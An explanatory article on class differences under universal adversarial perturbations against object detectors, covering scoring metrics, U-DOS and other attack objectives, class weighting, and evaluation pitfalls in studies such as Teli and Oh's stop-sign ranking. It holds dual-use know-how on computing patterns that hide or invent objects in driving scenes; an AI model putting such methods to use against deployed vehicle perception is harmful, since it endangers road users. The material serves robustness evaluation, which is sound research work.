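# How Universal Adversarial Perturbations Affect Different Object Classes in Object Detection

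## Object detectors, universal perturbations and what a class difference means

An object detector is a model that finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each one and names its class, such as person, car or stop sign. Self-driving cars and robots depend on detectors to perceive their surroundings. A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed, faint pattern that causes errors on most of the images an attacker adds it to. The pattern may harm some classes more than others, and a small number of researchers have studied which classes it hides.

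In an invented example, a detector finds two people, a car and a stop sign in a photograph of a street corner. After someone adds a pattern too faint for a human to notice, the detector finds only the two people. Even if a real detector behaved this way, it could be wrong to conclude that people are robust and stop signs are fragile, as most readers would be tempted to do. The conclusion can fail for several reasons, and the simplest involve how a detector produces its list of objects.

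### What a detector outputs, and how to score it

A detector outputs a box, a class and a confidence score for each object it finds. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, write the box as four numbers (the two coordinates of one corner, the height and the width) and note that some detectors add an objectness score, an estimate of whether the box contains any object. The user sets a confidence threshold and discards detections that score below it.

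An object "disappears" when its confidence falls below a threshold that someone chose. Suppose a perturbation lowers a stop sign's score from 0.95 to 0.60 and the people's scores from 0.98 to 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector still reports the people but not the sign. With a threshold of 0.8 it reports neither, and with 0.5 it reports both.

The raw output is messier than the final list, because a detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes for the same object. Non-maximum suppression cleans this up. Terven and Cordova-Esparza (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision*, give the usual procedure: drop the boxes below the confidence threshold, keep the most confident box that is left, delete every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeat until no boxes remain. This makes hiding an object harder than it sounds. If a pattern knocks out only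 the best box around the stop sign, the second-best box takes its place, provided it clears the threshold. The pattern has to push down the whole cluster. (Detectors in the DETR family, which use the transformer architecture, predict their final boxes directly and skip this step.)

"Overlap" here means intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels sideways, share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, which gives an IoU of 0.67. That counts as a correct detection if the evaluator requires an IoU of 0.5, but as a miss if the evaluator requires 0.75.

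Average precision (AP) takes all confidence thresholds into account, so there is no need to choose one. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes how AP is computed for the challenge built on COCO, a standard collection of photographs with 80 object classes. For each class, the procedure ranks all detections by confidence, then goes down the list and matches each detection to a true object if their IoU is high enough. At every step it computes precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). AP is the average precision over a grid of recall levels, with precision set to zero at levels the detector never reaches. A detector that finds only 40% of the stop signs, even at the lowest confidence threshold, therefore cannot score much above 0.4 on that class, even if all its detections are correct.

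AP depends on the order of the confidences, though, not their size. If a pattern lowered every stop-sign detection from around 0.9 to around 0.3 without changing the order, AP would stay the same, but a car with a threshold of 0.7 would stop reporting stop signs. AP and a count of vanished objects can therefore differ on which class was affected more, even when both are correct.

Papers use the terms AP (average precision) and mAP (mean average precision) inconsistently. Terven and Cordova-Esparza use AP for the mean over all classes, in line with COCO, which makes no distinction between AP and mAP. Nguyen and colleagues use AP for the mean over classes at one IoU threshold, and mAP for the average of those means over several thresholds. When comparing classes, it helps to use AP for a single class and mAP for the mean over classes. The calculation also differs between datasets. Terven and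 Cordova-Esparza describe 11 recall levels for the older PASCAL VOC dataset, which has 20 classes. For COCO, they describe 101 recall levels and an average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so scores from the two datasets are not directly comparable.

However mAP is calculated, averaging over classes can hide large differences between them. With 80 classes, a perturbation that reduced the AP for stop signs from 0.60 to zero and left the other classes unchanged would lower mAP by less than one percentage point.

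### Perturbations and their budget

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that an attacker designs to make a model fail. If the image is a list *x* of pixel values and the change is a list *r* of the same length, the model receives *x* + *r*. The attacker looks for the *r* that makes the model's error as large as possible while keeping *r* small. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) gives the most common limit on size, which is that no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount ε, called the budget (‖*r*‖∞ ≤ ε). On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 10 lets each pixel change by up to about 4% of its range.

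An attack on a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image, either changes that label or fails. Detectors can make more kinds of error. Winter and colleagues list objects that vanish, objects that get the wrong class, boxes that shift, and detections of things that are not there. The street photograph shows vanishing, and most of the evidence on classes and universal perturbations also concerns vanishing, so a class that is hard to hide may not be hard to mislabel.

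### One pattern for most images

Most attacks on detectors compute a new perturbation for every image. The idea that a single one might do for nearly all of them comes from work on classifiers by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, a paper that appeared at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2017. Let *k*(*x*) be the label that the classifier gives to image *x*. A universal perturbation is a vector *v* that satisfies two conditions:

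‖*v*‖ₚ ≤ ξ

P( *k*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *k*(*x*) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The bound ξ limits the size of the perturbation, measured in the chosen *p*-norm; *p* = ∞ gives the per-pixel limit above. The probability is taken over natural images, and δ is the largest share of them on which the attack may fail. The attack succeeds on an image if it changes the classifier's original prediction, even if that prediction was wrong.

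Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built *v* by going through a sample of images one at a time. Whenever the current *v* did not change an image's label, they found the smallest addition that would, added it to *v*, and trimmed the result to stay within a per-pixel limit. With 10,000 sample images and a limit of 10, the patterns changed the label of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 new images, depending on which of six networks they attacked. Even a sample of 500 images, less than one for each of the 1,000 classes, produced a pattern that changed the label one network gave to more than 30% of new images.

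The word "most" in this definition leaves room for large class differences. A pattern that changes 80% of labels may change 80% in every class, or it may change every label in four-fifths of the classes and none in the rest. Both patterns satisfy the two conditions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the classifier mostly assigned perturbed images to a few "dominant" labels. This finding describes which labels images receive after the pattern has fooled the classifier, but it doesn't directly show which classes resist the pattern.

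Universal perturbations are practical because the attacker computes the perturbation once and can then attack each new image with one addition and no further access to the model. Nguyen and colleagues report that several image-specific attacks on detectors need from one minute to more than ten minutes, while monitoring fast traffic requires at least ten frames per second. Some image-specific methods take 0.05 seconds per image or less, though, so speed alone is not a decisive reason to prefer universal perturbations. *Phantom Sponges* (2022) describes an attack that slows a detector by flooding non-maximum suppression with candidate boxes. It contrasts its pattern, which needs training only once, with an earlier attack that had to tailor a pattern to each image. However, both Nguyen and colleagues and Winter and colleagues describe universal perturbations as generally less effective than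 image-specific ones.

Reuse also changes what a class comparison can mean. An image-specific attack adapts to a particular stop sign's size, lighting and neighbours, whereas a universal perturbation is fixed before the photograph is taken. If the same perturbation is applied to a thousand stop signs and a thousand people, any difference between the classes must come from the objects, their surroundings, how the detector treats them, and the easily overlooked factor of what the attacker aimed at when computing the pattern.

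### Three things that authors call "universal"

The relevant sense of "universal" for comparing classes under a reusable attack is the one above, one pattern across many images. Detector papers also use the word in two other senses, and a search for "universal" and "class" will turn up both.

Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, use "universal" for a perturbation that attacks all the objects within one image at once. They borrow the mathematics of the 2017 idea from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, but replace the set of images with the set of objects in a single image. Each new image gets its own perturbation, so the attack would ordinarily be classified as image-specific. Their results on evening out robustness between classes therefore come from a different kind of attack than the one Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described.

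*Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2020) defines a universal pattern as one that works on all *instances of a category*. The pattern is camouflage for physical objects, designed to survive bending and folding and to look natural to people. Because each pattern is made for one category, it can show that an attacker can defeat that category, but it does not provide a common measure for comparing that category with another.

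Attacks also differ in how much of the image they may alter. The perturbation in the street photograph changes every pixel a little. A patch changes only a small region and is usually not designed to be invisible, since the attacker may want to print it and stick it on something. Patches can be universal across images too. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) computed a single patch for a whole dataset to suppress every detection, and reached a success rate of 56.1% with the patch at random positions. *DPatch*, whose patch cut a detector's mAP on PASCAL VOC from 71 to 25, reports that vulnerability differs between target classes.

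That finding makes it more plausible that classes also differ under faint full-image patterns, but it does not show how the classes would rank. A patch is strong and local, so its effect may depend heavily on where it sits relative to an object, whereas a full-image pattern reaches every object in the frame under the same per-pixel limit.

### Vulnerability is a relation

Class-dependent vulnerability means that a perturbation causes more errors on some classes than on others. A claim about it applies to a class only in combination with a particular detector, set of images, attack and budget. "Stop signs are vulnerable" is shorthand for something like "on these photographs, under this pattern at a budget of 10, this detector stopped detecting a larger share of stop signs than of people."

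The effect of the budget is the easiest of these to see. Every class keeps all its detections when the budget is zero and loses them all when the budget is large enough to turn the image into noise. Classes can differ only between these extremes, so the size of any gap must change with the budget, and the order of the classes may change too.

Results on classifiers give reason for caution about generalizing from one detector to another. A pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on VGG-19 changed 77.8% of that network's labels but only 53.6% of GoogLeNet's, and one computed on GoogLeNet changed 39.2% of VGG-16's. For detectors, Winter and colleagues found that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based models such as DINO. Their benchmark does not compare classes under universal perturbations, but it seems safe to infer that if a pattern barely disturbs a detector, we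 can learn little about that detector's class rankings from the class gap the pattern caused on another.

Differences between classes depend partly on how the attack combines the error from each object. If it sums the error over all objects, a class with many objects in an image can dominate the total. Chen and colleagues correct for this by averaging within each class before combining the classes. They showed the effect for single images, but it should also apply to a universal perturbation computed over a street dataset. If people far outnumber stop signs in that dataset, the sum would favour a pattern that hides people. Chance may also affect the class gaps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got a different pattern each time they shuffled their sample images, and the patterns had very little in common (a normalised inner product of at most 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction). Two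 attackers with the same method and budget could therefore get somewhat different class gaps, though that experiment did not measure them.

Results for a class can depend on both the images used to compute the perturbation and the images used to test it. Attackers usually compute universal perturbations from a sample that resembles the test images. Images within a class also vary in ways the label doesn't show, such as whether a stop sign fills half the frame or is only a few dozen pixels wide. A dataset with more small stop signs could make the whole class look more vulnerable.

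The first studies of detectors tested whether universal patterns for them exist. *G-UAP* (2019) showed that they do for detectors with a region proposal network, the component that suggests where objects might be. Its perturbation makes that network mistake objects for background. *Universal adversarial perturbations against object detection* (Li, Zhang and Huang, 2021) then introduced U-DOS, an attack meant to stop the detector from finding any objects in the image. The first ranking by class came the same year, in *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Teli and Oh, 2021), which compared five road-related classes. Stop signs came second, fourth or last in resilience, depending on which attack setting was varied and which of two measures was used.

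## Choosing and computing the perturbation

How an evaluator computes a universal perturbation can change which class looks weakest. Stop signs moved up and down Teli and Oh's ranking when only the attack's settings changed. The evaluator has to decide what kind of failure to cause, whether each class gets its own pattern, how strong the pattern may be, what the attacker knows about the detector, and which images to use.

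### Hidden, mislabelled and invented objects

Teli and Oh tried to make the detector miss objects. This is the easiest failure to measure for each class, because it only requires counting the objects that the detector found in the clean images but misses in the perturbed ones.

Wrong labels are harder to produce with a single fixed pattern. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) explains that a pattern meant to turn birds into cats has to act on the birds, whose size, colour and position differ in every photograph. But for classifiers, which have no boxes to match, *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) computes patterns that push one chosen class towards one chosen label, with a limited effect on the other classes. Classes are also hard to rank by how easily they are mislabelled, because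 this depends on the target label. A truck may be easy to turn into a bus and hard to turn into a stop sign, so the results form a table of class pairs.

Making a detector find a nonexistent object doesn't depend on what is already in the picture. For each class, Zhang, Sun and colleagues took one "guide" image, such as a photograph of a cat, and computed a pattern that makes the detector's internal features for other images resemble those of the guide image. They tested the patterns on 200 driving scenes from the BDD100K dataset that they had not used to compute them. With a perturbation budget of 16, the detector Faster R-CNN detected a nonexistent person in 99.1% of attacks, but a nonexistent rider in only 75.2%.

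Teli and Oh, who also used a version of Faster R-CNN, found that people were the hardest class to hide. The two studies used different images and budgets, so they are not directly comparable, but their results are compatible. If a detector were biased towards reporting people, a perturbation would rarely make it miss a real person but could easily make it detect one who isn't there. It would then be wrong to call the class "robust", since that describes only its resistance to missed detections.

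*Phantom Sponges* combines three goals in one loss. The first part raises the confidence of candidate boxes that would otherwise fall below the threshold. The second shrinks the boxes so that they overlap less and non-maximum suppression deletes fewer of them. The third keeps the final boxes close to those from the clean image. In one setting, the number of candidates reaching non-maximum suppression rose from about 80 to 9,000 per image, and the detector still found 77% of the original objects. With a stronger pattern and no weight on the third part, the number rose to 19,200 and the detector found only 18% of the original objects. The weights therefore largely determine whether such a pattern also hides objects.

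An attack may cause a different failure from the one intended. When the researchers applied the stronger pattern, computed on YOLOv5, to the older detector YOLOv3, only about 10 candidates per image reached non-maximum suppression, so the attack failed to transfer as a way of slowing the detector down. But YOLOv3 also found only 10% of the original objects, so a pattern designed to create false objects hid most of the real ones. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the pattern's structure from that of its strength. Still, it is a good reason to record all the errors on each class, including those the attack wasn't designed to cause.

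### One pattern for all classes or one for each

Researchers can compute one perturbation for all classes to find which ones a general attack harms most, or a separate perturbation for each class to find how hard that class is to hide when an attacker concentrates on it.

Shared and class-specific perturbations can rank classes differently. In a hypothetical example, a detector under a shared perturbation retains 60% of people, 50% of cars and 20% of stop signs. With a separate perturbation computed for each class at the same budget, it retains 55% of people, 15% of cars and 18% of stop signs. Cars fall from second place to last because the shared perturbation was a compromise between classes that happened to be weak against cars. No one seems to have published both tests for the same detector and classes.

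The best evidence that the choice of perturbation matters comes from an image classifier. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a perturbation budget of 8 to attack a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. A single perturbation shared by all classes cut overall accuracy from 94.9% to 20.9%, and accuracy fell in every class except "bird". When they computed a separate perturbation for each class, accuracy was around 10% or lower in all ten, and "bird" no longer had a real advantage.

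One plausible explanation would not carry over to detectors. Benz and colleagues note that universal perturbations for classifiers contain features of some dominant class. If the dominant class here was "bird", the pattern would have pushed pictures of birds towards the correct answer. A pattern that hides objects pushes them towards "background", which is never the correct answer for a real object. Class differences may therefore be less extreme under a shared hiding pattern, though the pattern must still compromise between classes.

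Researchers had already computed class-specific perturbations for classifiers. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, derived them directly from a network's weights, without any training images, and fooled networks on 34% to 51% of images. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, wanted to spare the other classes, because an attack that breaks every class is easy to notice. Computing the perturbation only on images of the chosen classes did little to spare them. When they tried this with five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 63.2 percentage points on those five and by 53.7 on the other 95.

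Using a separate loss for each group worked better, with one rewarding errors on the chosen classes and the other rewarding unchanged predictions on the rest. Accuracy then fell by 48.8 points on the chosen classes and 17.3 on the others, so sparing the other classes weakened the attack on the chosen ones. The gap could be wider on ImageNet, which has larger images. One pattern aimed at aircraft reduced a ResNet-152 network's accuracy by 78.7 points on aircraft and 16.1 on everything else.

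A class-specific perturbation can therefore affect other classes as well, unless its objective includes a term to protect them. Teli and Oh computed one pattern for each of their five categories, so their ranking answers the second question. Their objective has no term to protect the other categories. A fuller report would be a table with a row for each pattern and a column for each class. The diagonal would show how hard each class is to hide when it is the target, and the other cells would show which other classes the pattern also hides.

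Benz and colleagues point out that an attacker could not use a set of class-specific patterns against a classifier, because they would need to know the true class of each image before choosing a pattern. This objection is weaker for detectors. An attacker who cares only about stop signs could add the stop-sign pattern to every frame and ignore the results on frames without a stop sign.

### Budget, access to the model and separate images

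The gap between classes can shrink quickly as the perturbation budget grows. With the image-specific form of Zhang and colleagues' object-inventing attack, success rates on YOLOv5 ranged from 84.2% for cats to 99.9% for cows at a budget of 8. At a budget of 16 they ranged from 98.4% to 100%, so the gap fell from nearly 16 points to less than two. On Faster R-CNN at a budget of 4, the average over all eight classes was 0.8%, which is too low for a large gap between classes. Testing at several budgets takes more computing time but shows whether the order of the classes is stable.

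*Phantom Sponges* limits the Euclidean length of the whole pattern, so some pixels can change a lot if others change little. Its budget of 30 therefore can't be compared directly with Teli and Oh's per-pixel limit of 10.

It is tempting to use image-specific perturbations as a stand-in, because more results exist for them. The fabrication results suggest that this is unsafe for rankings. Zhang and colleagues ran both forms on Faster R-CNN with the same eight COCO classes and a budget of 16:

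| Invented class | Image-specific success (%) | Universal success (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cat | 55.7 | 55.1 |
| Laptop | 50.4 | 49.9 |
| Motorcycle | 48.7 | 25.0 |
| Dog | 46.3 | 40.1 |
| Bird | 40.4 | 44.3 |
| Car | 35.9 | 57.2 |
| Teddy bear | 32.3 | 35.3 |
| Cow | 27.2 | 25.8 |

Cars went from sixth to first and motorcycles from third to last. Each class had only one randomly chosen guide image, and replacing the guide image could change the success rate for dogs by about eight points, so I would not read much into the smaller differences. The success rates for cars and motorcycles changed by more than twice that much.

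How the perturbation is computed also depends on what the attacker knows about the detector. Teli and Oh computed their patterns with full access to the model, including its gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. Full access is the sensible default for testing one's own detector because it usually gives the strongest attack. An outside attacker may have to compute the pattern on a different model and hope it transfers. *Towards cross-task universal perturbation against black-box object detectors in autonomous driving* reports that universal perturbations can transfer between tasks, models and datasets.

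But a pattern can transfer to another model without preserving the gap in accuracy loss between classes. In their classifier experiments, Zhang and colleagues computed a pattern on VGG-16 that reduced accuracy by 69.3 points on aircraft and 17.7 points on other classes. On ResNet-50, the same pattern reduced accuracy by only 2.0 and 1.6 points, so both the attack's effect and the gap almost vanished. A pattern computed on ResNet-152 transferred better to VGG-16, with drops of 54.7 and 25.4 points, but the gap was still less than half of what it had been on ResNet-152. A class ranking obtained by transfer therefore partly reflects how well the two models match.

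Computing a pattern on several models at once can make it effective against all of them. *Phantom Sponges* reports that a pattern computed on three versions of YOLO together caused each version to pass between 11,800 and 14,500 candidates to non-maximum suppression. This pattern had a weaker effect on YOLOv5 than the pattern computed for YOLOv5 alone.

Finally, the images used to compute the pattern should be different from those used to test it, since a pattern may fit its own sample better than it fits anything else. *Phantom Sponges* used 1,500 images for the computation and 500 for the test. Zhang and colleagues give results by class for both sets, which makes it possible to see what happens to the gap. On YOLOv5 with COCO images, average success fell from 85.0% on the images used for the computation to 78.8% on 200 new ones. The loss was uneven:

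- cars rose slightly, from 91.7% to 92.6%
- cows fell from 88.1% to 76.8%
- motorcycles fell from 81.9% to 71.4%

The gap between the easiest and hardest class grew from 14 points to 23. With 200 images, an individual percentage can easily be off by several points, but it is hard to explain drops of ten points or more in some classes and none in another by chance alone. Scoring classes on the same images used to compute the perturbation would have hidden part of the gap. Teli and Oh took their images from COCO's training set, which the detector had also been trained on, and they describe no separate test set.

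### How U-DOS computes a hiding pattern

The 2021 ranking is based on Universal Dense Object Suppression (U-DOS), a method that Li and colleagues introduced. The description below follows Teli and Oh's account of the version they used.

The algorithm keeps one common pattern, **v**, and improves it one image at a time. For image *Iᵢ* it looks for a small update *vᵢ* that makes the detector less confident about whatever it still finds. It first runs the detector on the image with the current pattern and update added, and takes the set *R* of remaining detections. It then adds up their confidences:

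F(*Iᵢ*, **v**, *vᵢ*) = Σ P_obj(*r* | *Iᵢ* + **v** + *vᵢ*), summed over all *r* in *R*

P_obj is the probability of the most likely object class for a detection. If three stop signs remain with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, F is 2.0. A perfect attack would leave no detections, so F would be zero.

Lowering F alone would favour large changes, so the objective includes a penalty on the size of the combined pattern:

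choose *vᵢ* to minimise F(*Iᵢ*, **v**, *vᵢ*) + ‖**v** + *vᵢ*‖

In the example, an update that lowers F from 2.0 to 0.7 is worthwhile as long as it increases the penalty by less than 1.3. The algorithm starts with *vᵢ* = 0 and repeatedly takes a step in the direction that reduces the whole expression fastest. It uses the result to update **v**, then moves to the next image. After many passes, **v** reflects updates from the whole sample.

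The perturbation must also stay within a per-pixel limit, ‖**v**‖∞ < ξ, even if a larger change would hide more objects. Teli and Oh settled on ξ = 10, a step size of 20, up to 500 images and 250 epochs. They varied ξ and the number of epochs to see how this affected the different classes.

They made two changes to the original. One was to divide the L1 norm, the sum of all absolute pixel changes, by the number of pixels. They don't give a reason, but it may be to keep the norm from far outweighing the confidence sum. In an image with 800,000 pixel values, changing each by one unit gives an L1 norm of 800,000, compared with a confidence sum of perhaps 2.0. The division reduces the norm to 1.

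The other change was to drop a term that raised the probability of the background class. Teli and Oh wanted a simpler objective that would suit detectors in general, and not every detector outputs a background probability.

This second change could affect what the ranking measures. For the class-specific patterns, Teli and Oh included only the proposals that the detector assigned to the target category, and tried to remove the final detections of that category. A stop sign disappears from those detections if the detector either finds no object there or labels it a traffic light. A background term would favour the first outcome. Without it, the stated objective doesn't distinguish hiding a stop sign from mislabelling it. Teli and Oh don't report how many of the lost objects were detected as another class, so this flaw is only a possibility.

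### Which objects carry the most weight

Because F is a sum, it gives more weight to classes with more objects. In an image with 12 people and one stop sign, all with equal loss, the people account for 12/13 of the total, or 92%, and the stop sign for 8%. A shared perturbation computed using F might leave stop signs largely intact, and the evaluator might then conclude that stop signs are robust.

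Dividing the total by 13 doesn't help, because it leaves the proportions as they were. Averaging within each class first, as Chen and colleagues do, gives people and stop signs half the weight each. Their loss is:

L = (1/C) Σ_c (1/n_c) Σ_j [ℓ_cls(j) + ℓ_reg(j)]

*C* is the number of classes in the image. The inner sum runs over the *n_c* boxes *j* that belong to class *c*. Each box contributes a classification loss, ℓ_cls, for mislabeling the object and a regression loss, ℓ_reg, for misplacing the box. Chen and colleagues also cap both losses for each object, since one object's unbounded loss could dominate the others.

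One object can account for several boxes in this formula. Chen and colleagues worked with SSD, a detector that starts from a fixed set of "default boxes" spread over the image and matches them to the true objects. A large object usually matches more default boxes than a small one. If each of the 12 people matched two boxes and the stop sign, close to the camera, matched six, the sign would account for 6/30 of an ordinary summed loss, or 20%, instead of 8%. The class-normalised loss would still give each class half, but it counts boxes equally within a class, so a person in the foreground may weigh several times as much as one across the street.

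This loss balances the classes within each image, but a universal perturbation is computed over many images, and some classes appear in far more of them than others. Teli and Oh count 64,115 training samples for people in COCO and 1,734 for stop signs, a ratio of 37 to 1. An attacker who averages even a perfectly class-balanced loss over randomly chosen COCO images will still be attacking people most of the time.

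The classifier experiments in *CD-UAP* show how large this effect can be. With five chosen classes out of 100, random sampling fills about 95% of each batch with images from the other classes. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on the chosen five fell by only 8.0 points with this sampling, but by 48.8 points when images from those classes filled half of each batch. Keeping the random batches but giving the chosen classes 19 times the weight lowered accuracy by 48.2 points. The same attack can therefore make five classes look barely or highly vulnerable, depending on how they are sampled or weighted. A detector study that uses a shared perturbation should state how it balanced the classes within and across images.

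### Structured patterns for video

A more recent method weights objects by area. In *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025) compute one pattern for all the frames of a video clip. They attack Mask R-CNN, which outlines the pixels of each object and draws a box around it. Their loss combines errors on object pixels, errors on background pixels, and a term meant to lower the confidence of the remaining detections. The object-pixel part is an average over all object pixels, so a person who fills a quarter of the frame affects it much more than a distant sign does.

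The main novelty is the size penalty. U-DOS penalises the average change per pixel and has no preference about how the changes are arranged. Jacob and colleagues treat each colour channel of the pattern as a matrix and penalise its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. A matrix with few large singular values is a combination of a few simple row-and-column patterns, so the penalty favours regular, smooth-looking structure over speckle. They add a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm, which measures overall size. The full objective is

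minimise −(average loss over the frames) + Σ over channels of (λ₁‖δ‖\* + (λ₂/2)‖δ‖²_F)

where δ is one channel of the pattern, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. They report that the resulting changes lie mostly in the background.

They tested it on three sets of footage: seven scenes from the PETS 2009 surveillance benchmark, three camera views of pedestrians at a university building in Lausanne (EPFL-RLC), and 15 clips of a street crossing in Coldwater, Michigan. For comparison, they adapted two existing attacks that also use the nuclear norm. FW-Nucl builds up a structured pattern step by step within a fixed limit, and LoRa-PGD builds its pattern from two smaller matrices.

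The main score is the number of boxes in the attacked clip divided by the number in the clean clip, so a lower score means more objects were hidden. On PETS, the new method scored 0.06, the best LoRa-PGD variant 0.63, and FW-Nucl 1.04, or slightly more boxes than before the attack. On the Coldwater clips, the scores were 0.19, 0.34 and 0.82, in the same order. The new patterns also had a smaller nuclear norm than those of the best LoRa-PGD variant, about 41 against 60 on PETS and 38 against 68 on Coldwater, so a larger norm doesn't explain their advantage. A version restricted to the single largest component at each step had a much smaller norm still but hid fewer objects, scoring 0.45 on PETS and 0.42 on Coldwater.

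None of this shows which classes disappeared. The score counts all boxes together, including any false ones the pattern creates, and two of the three sets consist mostly of people. The Coldwater footage shows a road junction, so separate scores for people and vehicles would have been a natural addition. Jacob and colleagues do not describe testing the pattern on frames left out of the computation, and their method assumes a stationary camera, a condition that a camera mounted on a car would not meet.

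## Selecting images and scoring each class

An evaluator should count an object as hidden by the perturbation only if the detector found it in the clean image. Including objects that the detector had already missed can create a false gap between classes. Suppose a test set contains 100 people and 100 traffic lights. The detector finds 90 people and 50 traffic lights in the clean images, but only 45 people and 25 traffic lights in the perturbed ones. The perturbation hid half of the detected objects in each class, but counting every missed object would put the figures at 55% for people and 75% for traffic lights.

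Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, write the total error as a sum of two parts:

O(*x*′) − O_true = [O(*x*′) − O(*x*)] + [O(*x*) − O_true]

O(*x*) is the detector's output for the clean image, O(*x*′) is its output for the perturbed image, and O_true is the correct output. The first bracket is the error that the attack adds, and the second is the error that the detector already makes on the clean image. A comparison of how well classes withstand an attack should use only the first bracket.

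### Choosing images or choosing objects

Teli and Oh made the same point when they selected images for their ranking. The best detectors of the time scored below 60 AP on COCO, so a test on the whole dataset would have counted many of the detector's own failures as effects of the attack. They kept an image for a class only if the detector found at least one object of that class in the clean version.

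The rule requires the detector to find at least one object per image, so a photograph of 12 people stays in the test even if it finds just one of them.

It is also stricter for classes whose objects tend to appear alone. Suppose the detector finds each object in a clean image with probability 0.6, whatever its class. An image with a single stop sign passes only if the detector finds that sign, so the detector has found every stop sign in the selected images. An image with five people passes unless the detector misses all five, which happens with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Nearly all the images of five people pass, but the detector misses about 39% of the people in them even before the attack. An evaluator who counted those people as hidden by the attack would overstate how vulnerable the class is.

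The evaluator can instead select individual objects. Each detection in the clean image is matched to a labelled object of the same class, requiring, for example, an IoU of at least 0.5 and a confidence above the threshold. The matched objects form the baseline, and the evaluator ignores the rest. In the example, a photograph of five people would contribute three of them on average.

Selecting objects doesn't make the classes fully comparable. If the detector finds 90% of the people and 50% of the traffic lights, the baseline contains nearly all the people but probably only the easier half of the traffic lights. Reporting each class's clean recall next to its score under attack helps show this difference. Borderline objects also complicate the comparison, since an object with a confidence of 0.71 can drop below a threshold of 0.7 after almost any change to the image. Adding random noise with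 the same budget shows how many objects the detector loses this way.

Teli and Oh applied their rule to the detector's training images. They reasoned that the detector would be right more often on these images, and that the training set has enough examples of each class.

A detector may be more confident about images it was trained on than about new ones, and a confidence of 0.99 can drop further than one of 0.80 before the detector misses the object. Testing on training images could therefore make every class look more robust than it would be on the road. The ranking of classes would not change if this effect were equal across them, but it may not be. For example, a detector might fit a small number of stop signs more closely than a huge variety of people. Without a test on new images, the size of the effect is unknown.

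Testing on new images takes more work. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) used KITTI, a driving dataset whose official test images have no annotations. They split the annotated images three to one, retrained five detectors on the larger part and tested them on the other 1,871 images. For COCO they used the existing validation set, which doesn't require retraining. But that set has only 5,000 images, so it must contain far fewer stop signs than the training set.

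### Counting the objects that survive

Teli and Oh used two scores that Li and colleagues had introduced along with U-DOS. For *N* perturbed images and a confidence threshold θ, which Teli and Oh set to 0.7, they are:

image-level blind degree = (images with at least one detection above θ) / *N*

instance-level blind degree = (all detections above θ) / *N*

The names are misleading, because a higher value means that the detector is less blind.

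Both scores depend on how many objects an image contains. Suppose that, after the perturbation, the detector still finds each object it found in the clean images with probability 0.3, independently of the others and regardless of class. Each image in one group shows five people, and each image in another shows one stop sign. The detector finds at least one person unless it misses all five, so the image-level value for people is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. Their instance-level value is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. For stop signs, both values are 0.3.

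| Score | Five people per image | One stop sign per image |
|---|---:|---:|
| Image-level blind degree | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Instance-level blind degree | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Share of detected objects that survive | 0.30 | 0.30 |

People look almost three times as resilient as stop signs on the first score and five times as resilient on the second. This difference comes entirely from counting, since a person and a stop sign have the same chance of disappearing.

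The counting effect can reverse the ranking of two classes. If each person survives with probability 0.2 and each stop sign with probability 0.5, the image-level values are 0.67 for people and 0.50 for stop signs. People would rank as more resilient even though each person is more likely to disappear than each stop sign.

The image-level value also depends on whether objects in the same image disappear together. In the original example, if the five people always survived or disappeared as a group, the image-level value would be 0.30 instead of 0.83, while the instance-level value would still be 1.5.

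Nguyen and colleagues mention a variant that takes the ratio of such scores on the original and perturbed images. This corrects the instance-level score, since 1.5 divided by the five people found in each clean image gives 0.3. The image-level score stays at 0.83, because the detector found at least one person in every clean image and the evaluator would divide by 1. Comparing only images that contain exactly one object of the class would make the image-level score fairer. Teli and Oh don't report how many people, cars or stop signs their images contain, so readers can't make either correction to their results.

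Neither formula accounts for whether a detection is correct. If the perturbation hides the only stop sign in an image but makes the detector report two that aren't there, the instance-level value for that image is 2. The formulas also don't specify a class. Taken literally, an image of a stop sign and a parked car would still count as "not blind" if the perturbation hid the stop sign but the detector found the car. Teli and Oh give separate values for each category, so they presumably counted only the category under attack.

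**Retention** avoids most of these problems. For class *c*, it is

*R*_c = (baseline objects of class *c* that the detector still finds) / (baseline objects of class *c*)

"Still finds" should mean the same as it did for the clean image: the detector predicts the correct class with sufficient overlap and a confidence above θ. Images with many people add more objects to the calculation but do not raise the score.

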